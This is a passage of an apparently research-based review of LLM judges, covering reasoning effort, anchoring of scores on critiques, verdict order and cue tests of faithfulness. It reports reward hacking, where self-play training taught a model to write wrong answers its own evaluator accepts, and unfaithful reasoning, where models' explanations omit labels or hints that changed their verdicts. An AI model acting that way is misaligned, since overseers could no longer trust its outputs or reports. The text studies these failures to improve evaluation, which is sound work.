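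Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Scoring directly, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely score on 35 percent of pairs, and a tie counts as half correct. The mean picked the right answer on 69 percent of those pairs, so breaking ties should add about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points. The actual difference was 7.1 points. A finer scale does not help when using the most likely score, since GPT-4o tied slightly more often when it scored out of 99 than out of 9.

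The lost information is not necessarily gone for good. If c is the critique and s the score, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | c)] + Var(E[s | c])

The first part is the spread that remains after a given critique, and the second is the variation between critiques. A developer who samples a single critique sees only the first part, but averaging the scores from many critiques recovers the second. In the invented example, if critiques led to scores in the same proportions as direct scoring, one critique of each answer would put A ahead 56 percent of the time, B ahead 11 percent, and leave a tie otherwise. Averaging sixteen critiques of each would put A ahead about 99 times in 100. Wang and colleagues used one critique per judgment and acknowledge that they did not test averaging, which developers of trained reward models use routinely. Their result is evidence against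 using a single brief explanation. Direct scoring gets the same benefit as averaging from one pass that takes little compute.

### Choosing between two answers

The result reversed when the small models had to pick the better of two answers without scoring either. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78.3 percent of the time with an explanation and 64.6 percent without. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4 percent with an explanation to 33.4 percent without, far worse than guessing. Prometheus was trained to write feedback before grading, so grading without feedback may have been unlike anything in its training.

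Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts is harder for a model, and that reasoning helps small models more than narrowing hurts them. Asking the model to score both answers in the same prompt removed most of the need for an explanation, perhaps because the two scores work as an intermediate step. GPT-4o did not clearly need an explanation even when it only had to choose the better answer. Without one, it gained 1.9 points on RewardBench and lost 1.4 on MT-Bench.

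This helps reconcile the two sets of findings. Jayarao and colleagues had small models choose between two answers, a setting in which Wang and colleagues also found that reasons help. The teams also tested very different kinds of writing. Wang's team asked models with no thinking mode for a brief explanation, while Jayarao's let models reason for as long as they had learned to. When Llama-3.1-8B scored single answers to reasoning questions and the researchers took the mean, it did 11.7 points worse with the brief explanation, whereas Qwen3 did about 19 points better with thinking on the same type of question. Writing a few sentences about a proof may commit a model to a view of the proof without making it check the proof.

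Nobody has compared thinking mode with the best version of direct scoring for the same small model. Llama was right on 79.3 percent of RewardBench pairs when it scored each answer separately without an explanation and the researchers took the mean. When it chose between answers instead, its best result was 74.2 percent, which it reached with an explanation. A study that tests direct verdicts only in the format where small models do worst will overstate what reasoning adds.

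### Reasoning effort in stronger models

By 2026 most leading models routinely reasoned before answering, and researchers had begun to ask how much reasoning effort an evaluator needs. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models check 600 answers to very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy was 96.5 percent at the default effort and 96.4 percent at low effort. Effort did not significantly change the kind of error either, but more detailed instructions made the models noticeably stricter.

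Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to other work. The models saw the verified answer to each question, so they only had to compare two answers, not solve the question. The labels also came partly from the evaluators themselves. When at least 90 percent of the 60 set-ups agreed on an item, their verdict became the label, which settled 553 of the 600 items. That rule guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90 percent on those items and leaves little room for effort to change it. On the 47 disputed items, which people labeled by hand, changing the effort switched 13.5 percent of verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points on average.

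Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, chose a harder task with human labels. Their evaluators read records of AI agents operating a computer, up to 100 steps long, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. More thinking helped every model, but by less as the models got better:

| Evaluator | Change in thinking | Accuracy before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | off to on | 77.1% | 2.8 |
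| Qwen3.5-397B | off to on | 85.8% | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | very high to maximum | 87.7% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | very high to maximum | 89.5% | 0.4 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes up for the limits of weak models and offers little to strong ones. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The two weaker models went from no thinking to some, while the two stronger ones went from a great deal to slightly more, which would make the stronger models' gains smaller even if strength had no effect. GPT-5.5, one of the most accurate evaluators in the test, rose from 88.99 percent at medium effort to 89.50 at high and 90.36 at very high. That 1.4-point gain is larger than the one Qwen3.5-397B got from switching thinking on. All these differences are small for a test of 1,019 records, since rerunning an evaluator with some randomness changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts.

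The better evidence that a judge's strength affects how much thinking helps comes from comparisons that switch thinking fully off and on. The tests of the two Qwen models above are one example, and *Multi-Crit* is another. It reports clear gains for 8B models that judge text and images but little benefit for larger ones, and thinking sometimes amplified the larger models' biases.

Effort settings are also hard to compare between developers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call with thinking on, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Agreement among the five models on moral verdicts barely changed between modes, at 0.78 in one and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because this result combines such unequal amounts of reasoning, it is weak evidence about the effect of long deliberation.

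*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two models that cannot write reasons, and return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with three inexpensive reasoning LLM judges. The test material had human ratings and included essays, dialogues and chemistry answers. In each set of tests, each probability-only model was significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons with the LLM judges, and raising the judges' effort did not change this result. The two kinds of evaluator also made the same mistakes. When Jev, one of the probability-only models, was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Because the evaluators are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning as switching it on and off in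 one model would. It does suggest that longer reasoning does not help a model find the most important errors in rubric ratings.

### When to expect a gain

Reasoning is most likely to help when the evaluator has to work something out, such as whether a proof holds or a program runs. In nearly every comparison where reasoning gained more than ten points on such questions, the model was choosing between two answers without a solution to consult. A verified answer in the prompt removes much of that work, and clear definitions may too. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), where the prompt already set out what to look for, every model scored lower with thinking on.

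Written reasons help only when the model can reason usefully and its direct verdicts leave room for improvement. Qwen3-0.6B did not reason well enough on hard chat, and the largest evaluators have almost nothing to gain except on difficult material. Developers should also check how the system turns probabilities into a score. If it can use the mean, a single brief explanation is likely to reduce accuracy when a small model scores answers one at a time.

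These results fit what Oldfather expected of judges in easy cases and in chains of logical steps, but fit poorly with his worry about matters of overall impression. Explanations lowered the small models' scores on maths and code as well as on chat, which suggests that the cause is the narrowing of the distribution rather than anything specific to matters of taste.

### Hidden reasoning and critiques for readers

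The largest gains in these experiments came from reasoning that no reader needs to see. Requiring judges to publish their reasons is a different intervention, and the studies differ in whether they changed that requirement or the reasoning itself.

| Study | Hidden reasoning | Explanation in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Off or on | Same instructions in both modes |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Absent or brief |
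| Feng and colleagues | Left as it was | Absent or present |
| Sun and colleagues | Less or more | Always brief |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Low or default | Verdict only |

Thinking mode could produce the whole accuracy gain in the Qwen3 results even if the reply were a single letter, so those results don't give developers a reason to require critiques. A model that has thought for 3,000 tokens may also have reached its verdict before it starts writing the critique, even though the critique appears first in the reply. Liu's motorcycle experiment suggests that the order of critique and decision can matter.

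Feng and colleagues' data give some evidence of what a visible explanation adds when a model has already reasoned privately. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both reason before they reply, so removing the explanation left their hidden reasoning in place. On easy pairs, instability still rose from 0.072 to 0.082 for Gemini and from 0.115 to 0.142 for DeepSeek-R1. On hard pairs, it fell by 2 percent for Gemini and rose by 4 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures measure consistency. Testing accuracy would require trusted labels and all four combinations of hidden reasoning and visible explanation in the same model.

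## How a score becomes anchored to the text written before it

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A score that follows a critique therefore depends on the critique as well as on the question and the answer. Models also learn from human writing, where conclusions usually agree with the reasons just given, and this strengthens the critique's influence on the score. If the model writes a false sentence, it can only correct it later, not delete it, and a three-line critique leaves little room for a correction.

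Much of this dependence is useful. If a critique correctly finds an arithmetic error in a solution, the score should fall. The dependence becomes anchoring when it is undue, as when a score follows a wrong critique. An evaluator can also give a correct critique too little weight. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of LLM judges on students' maths, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score.

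### Measuring the dependence

To measure how strongly scores depend on critiques, a researcher can have an evaluator write many critiques of the same answer and draw several scores after each one. As before, the total variance splits into a part within critiques and a part between them. The share between critiques is

Var(E[s | c]) / Var(s)

Suppose the average score alternates between 4 and 8 from one critique to the next. The overall mean is 6 and each average is 2 points from it, so the variance between critiques is 4. If the scores after any one critique have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance within critiques is 0.25. Differences between critiques then account for 4/4.25, or about 94 percent, of the total variance, so the score depends almost entirely on which critique the evaluator wrote.

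With only one score per critique, a researcher can measure the total variance in scores but not how much of it comes from the critiques. *RAR^2* (2026) makes the same point about the related problem of separating real differences among answers from noise in repeated verdicts on one answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 LLM judges scored each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. This count shows that scores vary, but not where the variation comes from. With only a few scores per critique, the average scores will differ by chance from one critique to another, even if critiques have no effect. For m scores per critique, this chance variation equals the within-critique variance divided by m, and the researcher has to subtract it from the variance of the averages.

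A high share does not show that anything is wrong. Suppose an answer contains a real error and deserves a 4, and half of the critiques find the error. Now suppose a sound answer deserves an 8, and half of the critiques invent an error. The share is 94 percent in both cases, but the critiques behind the low scores are right only in the first.

A low share does not rule out anchoring either. If an evaluator writes the same false critique every time, the critiques do not vary, but they may still be causing every wrong score. When a model reasons privately, that reasoning can determine both the critique and the score, which would then vary together even if the score did not depend on the critique.

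To test for harm, a researcher has to keep the question and answer fixed, replace the critique with one known to be false, and measure how far the score shifts to match it. Repeating the test with a true critique shows whether the evaluator responds differently to true and false critiques.

### Swapping in other text

Zhuang and colleagues came close to this test when they gave MuseCritic critiques of other songs and its errors grew. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports a more controlled swap in an evaluator that reasons in compressed internal vectors instead of words. The researchers took 398 pairs of answers and changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a particular answer. When the evaluator both reasoned and decided under the changed rubric, the odds of its preferring that answer rose nearly a hundredfold (4.58 in log-odds). They then restored the original rubric in the prompt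 but kept the reasoning from the changed one, and the preference still shifted towards that answer. This shows that the reasoning affects the verdict, but it does not test the effect of a false critique, because the reasoning was sound under the changed rubric.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested inserted text that argued for false answers. Fourteen multimodal LLM judges rated wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and one written to persuade had no larger effect, at 12.5 points. When a plausible explanation was added to wrong answers that an LLM judge had called definitely incorrect, 36 to 39 percent were accepted. Any change to a prompt can change some verdicts, so the researchers also tried empty explanations that gave the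 answer no support. Only 10 percent were accepted with these, which suggests that most of the effect came from the content of the plausible explanations.

Adding an explanation reduced rejections of wrong answers by about 20 points for open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included. These explanations were part of the material under review, so the experiment doesn't show whether a false critique in an evaluator's own reply would have a stronger or weaker influence on it.

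A conclusion can act as an anchor even without a supporting argument. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice exam questions they had answered correctly. After seeing one peer give a wrong answer, the models switched to it 11.2 percent of the time. Adding a one-line rationale raised that rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

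Earlier scores can have the same effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 rated summaries for coherence and then for consistency with the source in one reply. Its two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which shows the evaluator a random number presented as an earlier score. The number contains no information about the answer, so it should not change the evaluator's score.

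### Putting the score before the reasons

A simpler way to stop a critique from influencing a score is to ask for the score first. Early experiments on dialogues found that the order affects the results. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), scores were generally higher when the reasons came first, but higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that writing the analysis first gave better results on 85 percent of its metrics. When the rating came first, it did not always match the reasons that followed.

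Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, separated the order from the instruction to reason carefully. The task was to review Verilog, a language that describes digital circuits. Each of 114 designs came in a correct and a buggy version, and the evaluator saw one version at a time. Three models had gained the most from a prompt that both moved the reasons ahead of the verdict and told the model to trace the circuit step by step. Mahmud then tried each change separately on those three. Their average accuracy was:

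| | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Step-by-step tracing | 72.2% | 86.7% |

Tracing the circuit after the verdict made replies about three times as long and did not help. In 15 replies across the study, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. In one, the model passed a circuit as correct and then explained that the circuit computed the wrong logical function. When the models gave their reasons first, they got all 15 right.

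These averages overstate the typical benefit, because Mahmud picked these models for their large gains. Across all 12 models in the study, the combined change added about four points, and the models that already reasoned at length hardly changed. The gain also had a downside for two of the three models. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 45 fewer correct circuits but missed eight more bugs. A team that considers a missed bug six times as bad as a false alarm would be slightly worse off.

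Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found the opposite on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Two LLM judges checked answers against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In five of eight settings, accuracy was highest when the judge gave the verdict before the critique, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The researchers also used the judges' verdicts to train small models. Verdict-first judging produced the best-scoring model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B.

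Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique anchors the verdict of a weak LLM judge. If so, dropping the critique should help about as much as postponing it, since either way no critique precedes the verdict. But the models trained on verdicts without critiques beat those trained on critique-first verdicts in only eight of the 16 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in one. Anchoring therefore can't explain all of the verdict-first advantage. Expecting to write a critique may change the verdict, or the differences may be partly noise, as many are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Giving the verdict first also made the LLM judges more lenient, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those it failed.

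Both results fit the earlier evidence that reasoning helps most when the evaluator can work out the answer. An evaluator can check whether a circuit matches its specification by tracing the signals, but a 3B model may know too little medicine for its critique to add anything reliable.

### When the anchor is the answer under review

An evaluator can also be anchored by the candidate answer, before it writes any critique. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied cases in which an evaluator accepts a wrong answer with tidy working, even though it could have solved the problem correctly on its own.

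The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The evaluator, Qwen3-4B, saw each question with a candidate's final answer and working, but had no reference answer. It could solve 93 percent of the problems by itself. Zhou compared four ways of using it on candidates from a model that had trained on its verdicts:

| What the evaluator had to do | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
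|---|---|---|
| Score the answer | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Recompute, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit to its own answer, then compare | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solve the problem without seeing the candidate | 1.0% | 1,319 |

In the third row, the evaluator could see the candidate answer the whole time. It had to write "My answer:" and its own solution before comparing the two, and the candidate passed only if they matched. About 90 of the 128 candidates were wrong, so 1.2 percent of the wrong ones is roughly one answer.

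A short argument explains why the last two rates are so low. Let A be the candidate's answer and S the evaluator's own, and suppose that S does not depend on A. The evaluator accepts only if S = A. When A is wrong and S matches it, S must be wrong too, so

P(accept | A wrong) = P(S = A | A wrong) ≤ P(S wrong | A wrong) = 1 − a

where a is the evaluator's solving accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Independence is needed for the last step, because it makes the evaluator's accuracy with the candidate in view the same as its accuracy when it works alone. With a = 0.93, the evaluator should accept at most 7 percent of wrong answers. The actual rate is lower because two wrong answers rarely coincide.

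The problems that candidates get wrong may be harder than average, which would make *a* lower than 0.93. But about 80 percent of the candidates were wrong, so even if all the evaluator's own errors fell on those problems, the limit would be only 0.07/0.8, or about 9 percent.

An acceptance rate of 71.9 percent is far above either limit, so the evaluator told to recompute was not solving the problems independently. Zhou attributes the excess to anchoring, but the reply format may also have contributed. The basic prompt asked only for a data record, with the score first and the explanation last. An evaluator that followed this order had nowhere to calculate before scoring, like the models in Mahmud's experiment that traced the circuit after the verdict. The commit-first prompt provided a place for the solution and replaced the evaluator's own score with a strict matching rule. The fall from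 71.9 to 1.2 percent probably reflects all of these changes, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Zhou also trained a model, Qwen3-4B, on such verdicts through self-play. The model wrote four answers to each training question and scored them itself, and training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The model had become better at writing wrong answers that pass. When training rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance did not rise in this way.

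The new errors also fooled evaluators not used in the training. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48 to 57 percent, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76 to 92 percent. Using the evaluator's independent solution as the reward prevented this problem. That reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the trained model did not become more accurate either.

Zhou got these results on easy maths problems with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. This artificial restriction kept the model's accuracy near 20 percent and left many wrong answers that could be accepted as correct. The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and in the main experiment the gap reached 74 points. With reasoning on, the model started at 84 percent accuracy on a variant of the same problems, and the gap was only 9 points.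 On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, there was no inflation. When Gemma-3-12B replaced Qwen as both writer and evaluator, inflation appeared in three of five runs.

### What each remedy can fix

Committing to an answer first helps only evaluators that can solve the problem. Zhou had evaluators pick the best of 16 programs and compared the share of picks they accepted with the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B model. It increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

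The solution an evaluator commits to must also determine its verdict. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six models questions that they had already answered correctly and repeated an unattributed wrong answer in the prompt. The models abandoned 66.5 percent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when the researchers simply asked again. An evaluator that writes down the right solution could therefore still abandon it. The matching rule in Zhou's experiment prevented that.

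An evaluator that solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer is guaranteed to reach its solution independently, which is useful when the candidate's approach is misleading as well as its result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 85 to 100 percent of the reviews where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had checked the work against the answer's own framing of the problem instead of the original question. But an evaluator that compares only final answers will pass a correct result with faulty working.

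Averaging over critiques, like majority voting, cannot remove an error they share. In the example with averages of 4 and 8, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points for a single score and about 0.5 for the mean of 16 scores, each from a separate critique. But if the answer deserves a 4, the mean is reliably too high, at about 6. Mahmud took five verdicts on each circuit from three models, and all five agreed on 93 to 94 percent of circuits. Majority voting never improved accuracy and lowered it by up to 1.3 points. Zhou found that even a panel of three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, let through 55 percent of the wrong answers.

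The members of a panel also have to work separately. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts by 53.5 points, to 93.7 percent. Seeing the other members' reasons added only 4.3 points to the effect of seeing their verdicts alone. The vote count after such a debate is much less informative than the number of voters suggests.

### Where no single answer is correct

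Zhou's bound does not apply to essays or advertisements, because they have no correct version for the evaluator to match, and the paper leaves open-ended work to future research. Averaging has the same strengths and limits here as in maths. An evaluator can still commit to criteria before it reads an essay, an approach similar to the reusable criteria that made verdicts steadier for Feng and colleagues.

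Criteria help only if the evaluator applies them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8 percent did for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

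Developers can make criteria more binding by turning them into yes-or-no questions and having a program add up the results. Asking each question in a separate call also prevents one verdict from anchoring the next. When Zhang and colleagues had their LLM judges assess all the criteria in one reply, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. Developers can also use the "evidence lock" in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which requires an LLM judge to quote the relevant passages before it scores them. Each yes-or-no verdict can still be wrong or influenced by a plausible answer, but a single false impression can't affect the whole score as easily.

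Criteria fixed in advance can bind an evaluator in cases no one foresaw, just as Schauer saw that broad judicial reasons can bind a court. For example, an advertisement may succeed because of a joke that no criterion mentions. If the evaluator may add criteria after reading the advertisement, it can give credit for the joke, but it can also invent a criterion to favor the answer it already prefers.

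## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An evaluator might favour an answer because it is labelled as an expert's, praise its clarity in the critique, and then give it a high score based on that praise. The critique would influence the score, as in the anchoring experiments, but it would not mention the label that led to the praise. To catch such omissions, researchers keep the answers fixed and change a cue, meaning a detail around the answers that should not matter. If the verdict changes by more than it would between identical runs, the cue caused the change, and faithful reasons should mention it.

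### Labels that evaluators do not mention

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each pair labeled the texts with supposed authors or dates. On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42 percent when the dates were swapped. None of the explanations in the study mentioned a label.

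Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and more kinds of label. The table shows results for date labels. A shift is the change in percentage points when the labels swap places, and a mention rate is the share of explanations that refer to the date.

| LLM judge | Shift, answers | Mentions, answers | Shift, stories | Mentions, stories |
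|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Across all models and labels, swapping the label shifted verdicts by an average of 18 points on answers and 23 on stories, while explanations mentioned the label 10 percent of the time for answers and 2 percent for stories. A mention does not show that the label had any effect. Qwen's explanations of its verdicts on answers referred to the supposed author's ethnicity 46 percent of the time, but swapping those labels moved the verdicts by only 3 points, which is within chance for 100 pairs.

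Dates can be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be outdated. This weakens the charge of bias but not the charge of unfaithfulness, because if the date was a good reason to prefer an answer, there was even more reason to include it in the explanation.

Both measures are crude. The shift is a net figure, so if 20 verdicts move towards the newer label and 5 move away from it, the shift is 15 although 25 verdicts changed. The mention rate covers all explanations, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. Gemma's 46 percent could therefore include the explanations for every verdict that the date changed, or for none of them. Where the mention rate is zero, no explanation for a changed verdict mentioned the date.

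The prompts in both studies required a choice before a reason, so the explanations could only account for a verdict already given. The same was true of the Chinese judges in Liu's motorcycle case who decided before writing. An evaluator that writes its critique first might mention labels more often. The six models in the second study also answer without long private reasoning, unlike most leading models today.

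### Hints in exam questions

The cue test comes from research on models answering questions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples biased towards a particular answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the final answers in that study followed the bias, while the written reasoning gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples.

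*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length named the cue more often than ordinary chat models, which rarely did. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic still found low rates later that year when they added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not evidence of fuller disclosure.

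Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates between 39.7 and 89.9 percent. The rate depends heavily on how a study decides what counts as an acknowledgment, so these higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. For one model, the highest and lowest rates were about 30 percentage points apart. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a study than between studies.

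Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their visible replies. This gap matters for evaluators because a published critique is part of the visible reply. The models in this test had to answer a question, not explain what influenced them, so a prompt that requires reasons might narrow the gap.

The way a cue appears also affects whether models mention it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, such as political views. Some prompts stated the preference outright and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. The researchers then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If F is the share of answers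 that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning says so, the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − V)

If half of all answers follow the preference (F = 0.5) and 60% of those mention it (V = 0.6), a fifth of all answers follow it without mentioning it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a software tool instead of the user's message.

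The cues that most often mislead evaluators, such as length and polish, are never stated outright. Evaluators may therefore mention labels in their reasons more often than they mention ordinary biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) similarly suggests that its own results arose because models can recognise and name a planted signal more easily than a bias they acquired in training.

### Cutting the reasoning short

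A cue test shows what the reasons leave out. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasons influenced the answer. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write step-by-step reasoning for multiple-choice questions, then asked it for an answer given only the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences did not affect it.

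| Questions | Answers that differ after a cut (average over cutting points) | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | +15.3 points |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | +1.0 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 12% | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | +0.8 |

The logic questions show that reasoning can strongly influence answers while hardly improving them. In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as in the first test. Replacing the reasoning with dots never raised accuracy, which suggests this model did not benefit from extra computation alone.

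On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often reach the answer without reasoning, so it relies on the reasoning less. By the same logic, a strong evaluator's critique would influence its verdict least on cases that are easy for it.

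A model could choose an answer immediately and then accurately describe how it did so, which means that reasons written too late to affect the answer can still be faithful. Tests that remove the reasoning can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measured how much a model's output changes when its reasoning is removed, and the more faithful of two models scored lower.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined the two kinds of test. Let x be a question without a hint and x′ the same question with one. Let c be the reasoning written without the hint, and c′ reasoning written with it that never mentions it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

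direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The second line of research removes the hint but keeps the reasoning written under its influence. Suppose an evaluator has an even chance of choosing answer A when it sees no label and reads its original critique, written without the label. Adding a label that calls A's author an expert, while keeping that critique, might raise the chance to 60 percent. Removing the label but using a critique written while it was visible might raise the chance to 65 percent. The label would then have added 15 points through the new critique, even though that critique doesn't mention it.

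Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects in all three small models they tested when the hint was a professor's opinion. They conclude that reasoning can omit a hint without being an afterthought, and that the omission may only mean the reasoning is incomplete, since no short text can list every influence. This fairly corrects the claim that such reasoning does nothing, but someone who reads praise for clarity in a critique still cannot tell that a label led to the praise.

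Repeated sampling gave further evidence that the explanations were incomplete. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations close to 90 percent of the time. When the hint was in metadata, extra attempts barely raised the figure. A model with a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would also reach about 90 percent after 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), but readers normally see only one critique.

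Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is unreliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted instructions into models' private reasoning, such as to avoid naming Lincoln, and the models' answers changed accordingly. When asked about the change, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning in 35.3 percent of cases when it was plausible and 5.1 percent when it was extreme.

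### Locking the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple reports the fullest cue test of evaluators' reasons and also tests the evidence lock. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under each condition. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92 to be ties.

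In one condition, the models saw no labels. In the "true" condition, the labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older program that extracts sentences from the document. (The second label was false for the paraphrases.) Another condition swapped these labels, and a placebo condition used badges that sounded credible but contained no information. In the last condition, the models saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the "true" ones.

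Each model received three prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A criterion-based prompt added four headings: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the third prompt, the evidence lock, the model first wrote notes under those headings, with supporting quotations, and could not edit the notes later. It then used only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and added up the scores.

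The table shows how Gemma-2-9B's 1,000 verdicts divided between the first summary, the second summary and ties.

| Prompt | Labels hidden | "True" labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| Criterion-based | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 |
| Evidence lock | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 |

After a false label was corrected, 76 to 85 percent of verdicts changed with the ordinary and criterion-based prompts, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 22 percent with the evidence lock.

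Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. These changes affected verdicts most with the criterion-based prompt, where the share favoring the altered summary rose by 8 to 14 points. The rise was 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt and at most 2 with the evidence lock. Conciseness was one of the criteria, so padding should have counted against a summary. The researchers suspect that headings such as fluency let the models reward a confident tone.

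### How far to trust these figures

The study has no confidence intervals. For a change between two conditions with 1,000 pairs each, the standard error is at most about 2 points (√(2 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.022). Gemma's 46-point shift with the ordinary prompt is therefore far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the ordinary and criterion-based prompts on padding and tone is much less certain. The standard error also doesn't measure how much rewording the prompts would change the results.

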